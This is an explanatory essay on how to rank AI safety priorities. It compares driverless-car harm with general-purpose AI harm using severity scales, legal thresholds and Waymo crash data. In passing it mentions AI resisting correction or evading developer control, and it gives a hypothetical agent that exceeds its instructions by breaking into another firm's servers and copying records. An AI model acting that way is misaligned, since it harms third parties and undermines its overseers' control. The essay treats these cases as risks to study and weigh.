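# Severity of harm and AI safety priorities: driverless cars, other domain-specific systems and general-purpose AI

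## What has to be decided, and the basic terms

AI safety is the work of preventing or reducing the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause. Money and skilled people are limited and the systems differ a great deal, so funders have to choose which systems to focus on. Suppose a foundation has $10 million this year and two proposals, each of which needs the whole sum. One team wants to make driverless cars better at detecting pedestrians in heavy rain. The other wants to find out whether general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents, could help an attacker build a weapon or could escape their operators' control. The car team is addressing a familiar kind of harm and can say roughly how it would measure success. The other team is addressing harm that could spread much further, but it cannot say with any confidence how likely that harm is or how much of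 it $10 million would prevent.

A foundation controls only money. AI laboratories, which face the same choice, decide what to train, what to release and how many staff work on each danger. Regulators control approvals and inspections, usually within one sector. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, cite the British Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which covers commercial shipping and would have to assure the safety of a general-purpose model that plans a ship's voyage. Individual researchers control little except their own time, though their choices of problem collectively determine what the field knows.

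### Terms

Severity is how bad the harm is if a failure happens, regardless of how likely the failure is. A crash that kills a passenger is more severe than one that dents a door. Breadth is how many people, places or sectors one failure can reach. A car that misreads a junction endangers the people at that junction, while a fault in a model used by hospitals, banks and ministries can affect all of them. A failure can also be broad but mild, as when a chatbot gives a million people the wrong opening hours. A scale that counts total deaths already includes breadth, so multiplying its score by breadth counts breadth twice.

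Probability is the chance that a given harm occurs over a stated period or amount of use, for example one dangerous failure in a million hours of driving. The stated amount matters because figures from the two fields rarely share a unit. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, whereas "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) are reported to succeed tens of percent of the time in tests of general models. They say that whether the gap is as large as it looks depends on what the model is doing when the safeguard fails.

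Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes (Σ *pᵢsᵢ*). A one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 deaths has the same expected harm as five certain deaths, but whether a funder should treat the two alike is much disputed. Marginal value is the harm that the next unit of money or labour prevents. If a hundred teams already work on how driverless cars' cameras perform in rain, one more may prevent very little further harm, however many people die on the roads.

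A domain-specific system is one that its makers build and deploy for one kind of task, such as driving. A general-purpose system, or general system for short, can do many kinds of task and has users in many sectors. For example, the same language model may draft a contract and then correct a computer program. The boundary between the two is not sharp. McDermid and colleagues point out that engineers can derive a driving system from a general model or build one with more traditional AI techniques. If they derive it from a general model, a weakness in that model may also affect the driving system, and money spent on understanding the model may also improve road safety somewhat.

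Correlated failure means that many copies of a system fail together because they share a defect or a trigger, as when one faulty software update makes every car in a fleet ignore the same sign. Safety engineers distinguish common mode failure, where systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they run the same software design, from common cause failure, where one underlying event such as a flood or a loss of cooling brings down several systems almost at once. The idea also applies to general models. McDermid and colleagues expect two supposedly different models to share limitations if their developers trained them on the same data. They therefore distrust proposals to use one AI system to confirm that another is safe, unless the two are different models with different training data. Correlated failure also gives domain-specific systems breadth, since one defect can make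 ten thousand identical cars fail in many different places.

### The claim that general AI differs in kind

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) made an early version of the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, using cybersecurity as the benchmark. (Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist; his co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is presumably a joke.) When a security system fails, somebody loses money or privacy, or perhaps a life, and in most cases the damage is tolerable. They consider failures of narrow AI, their term for domain-specific systems, about as serious. They call failures of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that could move between domains as a person can, "fundamentally different".

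Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that a company that suffers a break-in can repair the hole and do better next time, and that it usually loses only some of its data. With a superintelligent system, one well beyond human ability, they think a single failure might cause a catastrophe that leaves no chance to learn from it, and that control is all or nothing. Security staff try to reduce the number of successful attacks, but with AGI the number would therefore have to be zero. They conclude that zero is out of reach because every security system eventually fails, a claim they call the Fundamental Theorem of Security. Ordinary testing does not help either, because software companies find faults by releasing almost-finished programs to advanced users, and they would get only one test run with a system beyond human ability.

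Yampolskiy and Spellchecker treat AGI as a superset of all narrow AIs, so it can fail in all the ways they can, in further ways when those failures combine, and perhaps in new ways that threaten humanity. They believe that domain-specific systems alone could give people most of the benefits of AI. Such systems cannot switch domains without significant redesign (Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, cannot sort mail). They consider telling narrow projects from potentially general ones an open problem of fundamental importance.

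This argument about superintelligence is coherent, but it applies only partly to the foundation's choice. A general-purpose system, as defined above, only has to do many kinds of task and need not be superintelligent. Current general models fail often, usually only in part, and their developers correct them, so their failures are not yet all-or-nothing. The paper's evidence is a list of failures of narrow systems, which cannot show how a superintelligent system would fail. It is also not obvious that failures of narrow systems are always moderate, since the list includes a nuclear early-warning system, which is as domain-specific as a chess computer.

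Another account ties severity to what a system controls. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, repeat the 2016 claim, but introduce it by remarking that current AI can do harm only through the power that people put directly in its control. On that account, one should ask first what a system has access to, and only then how general it is. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made a similar argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems, and thought it unnecessary to invoke superintelligence to discuss them. They argued that a system that only makes recommendations has relatively limited potential for harm, while one that runs an industrial process can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct. They expected accident problems to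 grow more important as systems gained autonomy, so on their account the danger increases gradually.

### The main positions

Some people would put catastrophic risk first and so lean towards the general-purpose proposal. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two routes to human extinction on which this view relies. The first is accident or malicious use, with biological and chemical weapons the main concern. The second is an AI system that pursues goals contrary to human interests and becomes capable enough to resist correction. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that many policy proposals fail to account for the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely.

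Swoboda and colleagues find that both supporters and critics in this debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and they propose keeping "existential" for human extinction. A funder has good reason to insist on the distinction, because an argument for spending the whole budget to prevent extinction may not hold for a disaster that kills ten thousand people.

The opposite view gives priority to harm that is already occurring. Its best-known form is what Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument, which says that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies by drawing attention and resources away from misinformation, violations of privacy and biased algorithms. They associate it with an editorial in *Nature* and with critics such as Timnit Gebru and David Thorstad. They find no evidence that such talk caused the boom in AI investment, for which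 the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and they observe that more investment could pay for work on both present and future harm. This answers the claim about causes, but a foundation must still choose what to fund because it can spend each dollar only once. Putting present harm first also does not mean putting cars first, since general-purpose systems already produce misinformation and biased output.

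Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, defends a milder version that would prioritize measurable risks while still considering unlikely catastrophes. She answers the objection that today's remedies will not scale to superintelligence by noting that aircraft inspection grew into strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. This is her clearest disagreement with Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, who deny that there would be any later failures to learn from.

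Kasirzadeh also cites a literature review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which examined 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and by Kasirzadeh's account only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out online forums and all but a sample of influential preprints, though much of the discussion of AI safety takes place in forums and preprints. The review is good evidence that published safety research is broad, but it provides little evidence about where additional funding would prevent the most harm.

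In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would remove the division. For them, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased decision or a terrorist attack, and projects should compete on their expected contribution to that aim. They reject narrower conceptions that confine the field to future catastrophes or to the methods of safety engineering. They want laboratories to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to be open to research that is not presented as a defence against catastrophe.

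Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that catastrophic risk would then lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it had more merit, though they suspect that it does not. This seems like the right rule for the foundation, but applying it requires estimates of probability, severity and marginal value, which the foundation lacks.

A last group of writers holds that safety is a property of a system in the setting where it is used. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, use the example of phishing, in which a fraudulent email leads its reader to a harmful web page. The text of the email is ordinary, so a model given only that text cannot tell fraud from marketing, and email scanners and lists of blocked addresses are better defences. They also want to know the "marginal risk" of releasing a model, meaning the risk it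 adds to what existing tools already allow, which differs from marginal value. They allow exceptions, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. Cullen O'Keefe replied, in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, and that finding the right level for each measure takes skill.

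Engineers reach a similar position. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched problems listed by Amodei and colleagues with real deployments, and traced the failures largely to poor interaction between the technology, its users and the organisations around it. Their handful of chosen cases illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is. McDermid and colleagues compare a humanoid robot in a care home, where it must limit its force near frail people, with the same robot in a factory, where the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance. The setting is fairly easy to state for a driverless car, because its makers specify an operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it should work), but a general model has no such list. McDermid and colleagues also accept that some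 dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), could have a much wider impact than the faults engineers look for in a single application.

Whichever view the foundation favours, it first needs a way to rate how bad a failure could be. It can then assess driverless cars, followed by general-purpose systems together with narrow systems whose failures could be catastrophic. After both assessments, it can compare common, limited harm with rare, vast harm before dividing the money. Two questions remain, mainly for laboratories and regulators: whether safety research should come before more capable systems, and how much capability, if any, a system loses when its developers make it safer.

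## Rating how bad a failure could be

Engineers were rating failures in cars and aircraft by severity long before anyone did so for AI. They use the ratings to decide how carefully to build the parts that could cause those failures. The foundation wants to compare very different kinds of failure, and a scale that works well for engineers may be poorly suited to that.

### Cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 is the international standard on faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It counts only physical injury to people as harm, so damage to property does not affect a failure's severity rating (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*).

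To apply the standard, engineers pair a hazard, such as brakes that engage without a command, with a situation, such as driving in dense motorway traffic. They give the pair three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are fatal or that the victim may well not survive). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in that situation. E4 means more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. C3 means that fewer than nine in ten could avoid it.

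A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least demanding) to D. The table is equivalent to adding the digits, with a total of 10 giving D, 9 C, 8 B and 7 A. Below 7, or if any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough. Unwanted braking in traffic might score S3, E4 and C3, which gives D. If nearly every driver could correct the fault (C1) and the situation were rare (E2), the total would fall to 6 and the hazard would get no integrity level, although it could still kill someone. The integrity level therefore determines how rigorously a component must be developed, while only the S rating measures how bad its failure would be.

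This method is hard to apply to driverless cars. Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for a vehicle with nobody at the wheel. Engineers could rate every hazard C3, which reduces the three factors to two, or they could count on pedestrians and other drivers to get out of the way. Koopman and Widen also note that the standard does not explicitly require adding up the risk from all of a vehicle's hazards, and that it concentrates on departures from the design intent. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may be doing what its designers intended, and it injures nobody directly. UL 4600, a standard specific to autonomous vehicles, defines loss more broadly to include damage to property and the environment, and it strongly recommends adding up risk over the whole vehicle.

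Aviation regulators set a maximum rate for each class of failure. In its guidance on large aeroplanes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies failure conditions as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A minor failure may occur at most about once in a thousand flight hours. The limit is a hundred times lower for each more severe class, so a catastrophic failure may occur at most once in a billion hours. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however improbable the fault is.

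Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from the record of large aeroplanes, which historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours. The aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aeroplane has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and they divided that rate equally among them, which allows each condition about once per billion hours. Nobody can yet derive a permitted rate for a general-purpose AI model in the same way, because it has neither an accident record nor a countable list of ways to fail.

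### Scales for AI harm

Much of the recent work on rating AI harm builds on a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The framework, set out in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy. It also separates a harm event, in which somebody certainly suffered harm, from a harm issue, in which nobody did but somebody reasonably could have. Suppose a driverless car fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. The same fault is an event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss (one kind of issue) if the pedestrian jumps clear, and an issue but not a near miss if the junction is empty.

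Hoffmann and Frase's framework classifies harms but leaves grading their severity and spread to later work. In their work with about a hundred real incidents, the people classifying the incidents agreed most readily about deaths and much less about intangible harm, which shows that intangible harm is harder to grade. For example, a camera at a Scottish football match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball, and reasonable people could disagree about whether this harmed the fans or the referee at all.

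*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) turned the framework into a graded scale, drawing also on work by Simon Mylius. The scale has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and describes each level for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, discrimination, damage to democratic norms and loss of privacy. The paper reports a three-round Delphi study, held in late 2025 with 272 experts, in which participants gave anonymous ratings and saw one another's answers and reasons between rounds. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across the levels, so they could say that a risk would probably do little damage but might do a great deal.

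The financial anchors have a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. In a pilot test, the researchers found that some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, which was then the lower limit of the top level. They raised that limit to $100 billion but left the upper limit of the level below at $10 billion. They acknowledge that a loss of $50 billion now falls between the two levels.

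The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a similar five-level scale to rate past incidents across thirteen kinds of harm. A language model reads reports of each incident and assigns the ratings. The project says the model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the supporting article.

Legislators have preferred a single threshold. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A frontier model is, roughly, a general-purpose model trained with an exceptional amount of computing power. According to an analysis for the California State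 Assembly, the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

The amended text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same figures. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of the bill with a threshold of 100 people. The amendments aligned some of New York's key definitions with California's, so New York probably halved the threshold more to make the laws consistent than because it had changed its view of how much harm is catastrophic.

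The state definitions require both a certain level of harm and a certain type of system. Hoffmann and Frase mention that an algorithmic system played a part in the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people. Each crash killed far more than 50 people, but neither would count under the California definition, because an aircraft's control software is not a frontier model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) sets a much higher threshold, reserving "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI classes a model's capability as High if it could amplify existing routes to such harm and as Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. Both levels refer to the same amount of harm, so a Critical model's failures would not necessarily kill more people than a High model's.

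Inferring severity from capability is also risky. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reviewed more than 200 incidents and concluded that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with what models can do, since many incidents involved single-purpose systems. The incidents came from a database that relies on journalism and so favours striking stories. More importantly for OpenAI's threshold, past incidents provide little evidence about harms on a scale that AI has not yet caused.

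The table gives the classes side by side. The amounts are in US dollars.

| Scale | Class | Harm to people | Money or property | Other anchor or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | S0 | No injuries | Not rated | |
| | S1 | Light or moderate injuries | Not rated | |
| | S2 | Severe or life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Not rated | |
| | S3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Not rated | |
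| EASA (large aeroplanes) | Minor | Some physical discomfort for passengers | Not rated | At most about 10⁻³ per flight hour |
| | Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Not rated | At most about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour |
| | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people on board | Not rated | At most about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour |
| | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Not rated | At most about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
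| Saeri and colleagues (AI) | 1 Negligible | No more than minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| | 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people exposed |
| | 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Data on up to 1 million people exposed; systematic voter suppression |
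| | 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people exposed; authoritarian takeover |
| | 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global loss of privacy; authoritarian lock-in |
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident; frontier models only |
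| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident; frontier models only |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Used to define High and Critical capability |

### What a single level leaves out

Suppose a faulty update gives 10,000 driverless cars the red-light defect. Each car drives ten hours a day, and the defect kills one person for every 50,000 hours of driving. The fleet drives 100,000 hours a day, so two people die each day until somebody corrects the fault. The death toll is two if the operator withdraws the update after one day, 12 after six days, and 120 after sixty days.

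An engineer using ISO 26262 would rate every case S3, because the rating describes what one car could do to the people around it. It leaves out how many cars share the defect and how long the defect takes to notice and correct, though these determine whether two people die or 120. On the Delphi scale, two deaths would be level 3 and 120 would be level 4, but the rater must first estimate that delay to choose between them.

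A severity rating can also miss how widely a harm spreads when the harm to each person is small. The MIT AI Risk Repository rates incidents one at a time, so by its own account its scale misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. A recruitment model that is slightly unfair to some applicants might rate as negligible at each employer that uses it, even if thousands of employers do. A rating based on totals also treats twelve deaths at one junction the same as twelve deaths in twelve cities, though the second pattern is harder to recognise as a single fault.

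Harms of equal size can differ in whether anyone can undo them. A bank can refund a mistaken payment, but a company cannot recall medical records that strangers have copied. *Name it to tame it*, on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes reversibility and the potential to recur among the dimensions of harm, alongside scope and scale. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses reversibility to separate its two highest tiers of deployment, with "critical" meaning irreversible harm and "high" meaning significant but recoverable harm. However, it assigns whole fields to a tier and puts all of healthcare in the top one, even though a wrongly booked hospital appointment is usually easy to put right.

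Syed and colleagues also rate individual failures of AI agents by the scope of the harm, how reversible it is, how autonomously the agent was acting and the chance of detecting the problem before it does harm. In one example, an agent deletes active files because they match the word "old". The severity depends largely on whether a backup exists, which is a fact about the user's office rather than the agent. They present their ratings as illustrations and have not tested them.

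Detection matters most for failures whose harm comes later. If a thief copies a model's weights, nobody is injured that day, so a scale that counts only confirmed harm would rate the theft as negligible just when a quick response could do the most good. CSET's category of harm issues does cover such a case, but it doesn't rate how severe the case is.

To address these omissions, the foundation could ask both teams to describe briefly, alongside the level, how many people one failure could reach, how many copies of the system would fail the same way, how long it would take to notice and stop the failure, and which losses would be permanent. The car team could answer fairly well. The other team would have to guess at several answers, but the foundation would then know which parts of the rating were guesses.

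### How ratings mislead

The top class of a severity scale usually has no upper limit. S3 covers a crash that kills one driver and would also cover a defect that killed thousands. This isn't a problem for a car company, where one possible death is enough to justify the most careful work. But a funder who used the same classes to compare AI failures could not distinguish a local disaster from a national one. EASA's top class has the same limitation, because it covers everything from multiple deaths upward.

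The Delphi scale reaches much higher, but its classes are very wide. Level 4 runs from about a hundred deaths to a million, a ten-thousandfold range. Level 5 includes both slightly more than a million deaths and human extinction, so it does not make the distinction that Swoboda and colleagues wanted the word "existential" to preserve.

A more serious problem is that harms at the same level can differ greatly in severity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to more than 100 million deaths than to more than one million. The figures for death and money are also inconsistent. If the two lower limits of level 5 were equivalent, $100 billion would equal a million deaths, or $100,000 a life. The California threshold implies about $20 million for each death or serious injury ($1 billion divided by 50). OpenAI's implies something like $100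 million per person, taking $200 billion and 2,000 people as an example. Anyone who treats two harms at the same level as equally bad is accepting a price on life, although none of these bodies claims to have set one.

The US Department of Transportation valued a life at about $13 million in 2023 when it weighed the costs and benefits of safety rules. At that value, $100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 8,000 deaths. The Delphi scale rates a $100 billion loss as catastrophic but 8,000 deaths as only severe, and the death toll would have to be more than a hundred times higher to count as catastrophic. The scale's threshold for financial catastrophe is therefore much lower than its threshold for physical catastrophe. Experts estimating the chance of a catastrophic outcome would have answered different questions depending on whether they were thinking of money or deaths. Saeri and colleagues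 recognise that some experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

Doing arithmetic with the levels causes further errors. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid of probability against severity, and some multiply the two ranks to get a score. Suppose severity follows the Delphi levels and probability gets rank 5 above 10%, rank 4 from 1% to 10%, rank 3 from 0.1% to 1%, and so on. A 60% chance of ten deaths scores 5 × 3 = 15. A 0.5% chance of 500,000 deaths scores 3 × 4 = 12, so it looks smaller. The expected number of deaths is 6 in the first case and 2,500 in the second.

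Multiplying the ranks fails because they are only labels for ranges. Adding them can work if every step on both scales represents the same multiple, because the ranks then behave like logarithms, and adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers. Adding also fails here (8 against 7), because level 4 is much wider than the probability ranges.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that such reversals can be systematic. In a two-by-two matrix, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and count as high above 0.5. A hazard that is low on both is rated low, and a hazard that is high on only one is rated medium. If worse hazards are rarer, so that probability equals 0.75 minus severity, a hazard with severity 0.4 has probability 0.35 and expected harm of 0.14, and it is rated low. A hazard with severity 0.7 has probability 0.05 and expected harm of 0.035, but it is rated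 medium. Under this assumption, every medium hazard has less expected harm than every low one, so ranking such pairs at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

Cox's warning is especially relevant to the foundation, which is also comparing frequent, smaller harms with rare, larger ones. He concludes that people can still use a matrix, but need to take care and explain the judgements built into it. Where the foundation has even rough numbers for probability and deaths, it should multiply them instead of using ranks.

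A related weakness of averaging ranks is that the mean can hide the chance of a catastrophe. An even chance of level 1 or level 5 has a mean of 3, the same as a certainty of level 3, though only the first could kill a million people. In the Delphi results, the mean severity was 3.49 for dangerous AI capabilities and 3.44 for false information, although the experts thought dangerous capabilities were considerably more likely to cause a catastrophe. The full spread of their ratings is more informative than the mean.

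### Two failures on two scales

The red-light defect can be compared with a failure of a general-purpose agent, using invented figures. In the first case, the operator withdraws the update after six days, when 12 people have died and the crashes have caused $5 million of damage. In the second, a company asks the agent to test some software, and during the work the agent breaks into another firm's servers. Nobody is hurt, but the agent copies identifiable records on three million people, and the breached firm loses $400 million in repairs and interrupted business.

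On the ISO 26262 scale, the driving defect is S3, the highest severity. If low sun at traffic lights takes up a few percent of driving time, exposure is E3, and with no driver to intervene, controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 9, which gives integrity level C. The intrusion causes no physical injury, so it is rated S0 and gets no integrity level. ISO 26262 covers only road vehicles, so no engineer would formally apply it to the agent, but a funder who counts only deaths and injuries would rank the two failures the same way.

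The Delphi scale reverses the order. The driving defect is at level 3 for both physical harm and property damage. The intrusion is at level 1 for physical harm, but at level 4 for financial loss because of its cost and for privacy because of the number of people affected. If the foundation takes each failure's highest rating, the intrusion is severe and the driving defect is substantial.

The two scales rate the same facts differently because one counts only injuries and the other also counts money and privacy. The Delphi result also depends on how the scale equates money with lives. At $13 million a life, 12 deaths are equivalent to $156 million, which would put the driving defect at level 4 as well. By the same conversion, the intrusion's financial cost is equivalent to about 31 deaths. Someone who finds it absurd to rank a data breach above 12 deaths is probably rejecting that kind of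 conversion. The foundation should openly settle whether to use it before asking anyone for ratings.

Small changes to the story also change the ratings. If the operator takes sixty days to find the fault, 120 people die and the driving defect reaches level 4 without any conversion. If the agent enters the servers but copies nothing and does no damage, the intrusion falls to level 1 by actual harm, although the agent has shown the same tendency to exceed its instructions. Under CSET's framework, the intrusion would still count as a harm issue, and the team studying general-purpose models would reasonably regard it as a serious finding.

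Neither failure as first described meets the threshold in SB 53, because the intrusion costs less than $1 billion and the driving defect kills fewer than 50 people. Even if the defect killed 120 people, the law probably wouldn't cover it. An engineer who traced all the crashes to one update would plainly consider them a single failure, but a court might not treat crashes in many cities over two months as a single incident. The cars' software would also have to be a frontier model for the law to apply.

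## Driverless cars: how far one domain's failures can reach

Real driverless cars have caused nothing as deadly as the invented red-light defect, but several real defects have affected every car in a fleet. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, which has by far the largest driverless fleet in the United States and publishes detailed crash data. By Waymo's own figures, its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. California nevertheless banned Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026.

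### The limits on one car

A car can hurt only the people inside it and those it can reach, and how badly it hurts them depends heavily on its speed. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had got out of a queuing car near a school and hurried across the road. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) reported preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, that the car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and that the child had minor injuries. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 65 mph the same car would have had almost 15 times as much.

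A robotaxi can carry only a few passengers. It could kill more people than that if it hit a bus or started a pile-up, but the death toll would probably still be in the tens.

The operational design domain limits harm further. Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas and had offered freeway rides in only five of them, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The company can also narrow the domain when something goes wrong, for example by keeping its cars off roads that may flood. Widening the domain increases the potential for harm, as when adding freeways brought higher speeds and construction crews working on foot in closed lanes.

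In two earlier crashes, a self-driving car directly harmed one person, but the consequences for its operator extended well beyond that car. In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver on board, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a street. Uber kept its test cars off public roads for most of that year. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived, but California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars because they shared the software that had decided to pull over. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a year later.

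### Waymo's injury figures

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
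| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It builds the human benchmark from police crash records and state estimates of the miles people drive. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same counties and excludes freeways. Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so Waymo weights the benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most.

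Waymo compares its fleet with human drivers by counting crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would give a much lower rate for human drivers, whereas Waymo's fleet usually contributes only one vehicle to a crash. Waymo also raises the human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

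These are the company's own figures, although peer-reviewed journals have published the method behind them and other researchers can download the data. The number of serious crashes is also small. Waymo's percentages imply about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. If Waymo cannot get a police report in time, it lists the crash's status in this category as unknown, so the true count could be higher. Even if it were six, the reduction would be about 90%.

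The benchmark matters too, because it averages over all drivers, including drunk ones and people in old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, that compared Waymo's cars with recent models over 25 million miles and still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims. Waymo cannot yet adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark also excludes freeways, so the 95% figure is not evidence about how safely the cars drive there.

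The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports the results, which cover about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, although their crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. This result is consistent with Waymo's 95%, since the institute counted milder crashes over an earlier period, and it supports the general finding that the cars crash less often.

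Raw crash counts can give the opposite impression. Land Line, in *California to Waymo* (2026), reported that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. But Waymo has most of the cars, and operators have to report even slight contact. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

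The foundation proposes to improve the detection of pedestrians in heavy rain. Over 271 million miles, Waymo counts seven crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt, against about 93 for human drivers over the same distance. Perfect detection in rain could have prevented at most those seven crashes, and probably fewer. The work might prevent more crashes for a company whose cars detect pedestrians less reliably, or for a much larger fleet.

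### Why the death rate is still unknown

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). NHTSA's early estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). At either rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles (2.98 at the 2025 rate and 2.8 at the 2026 rate). The national rate includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, so it is only a rough guide to city driving.

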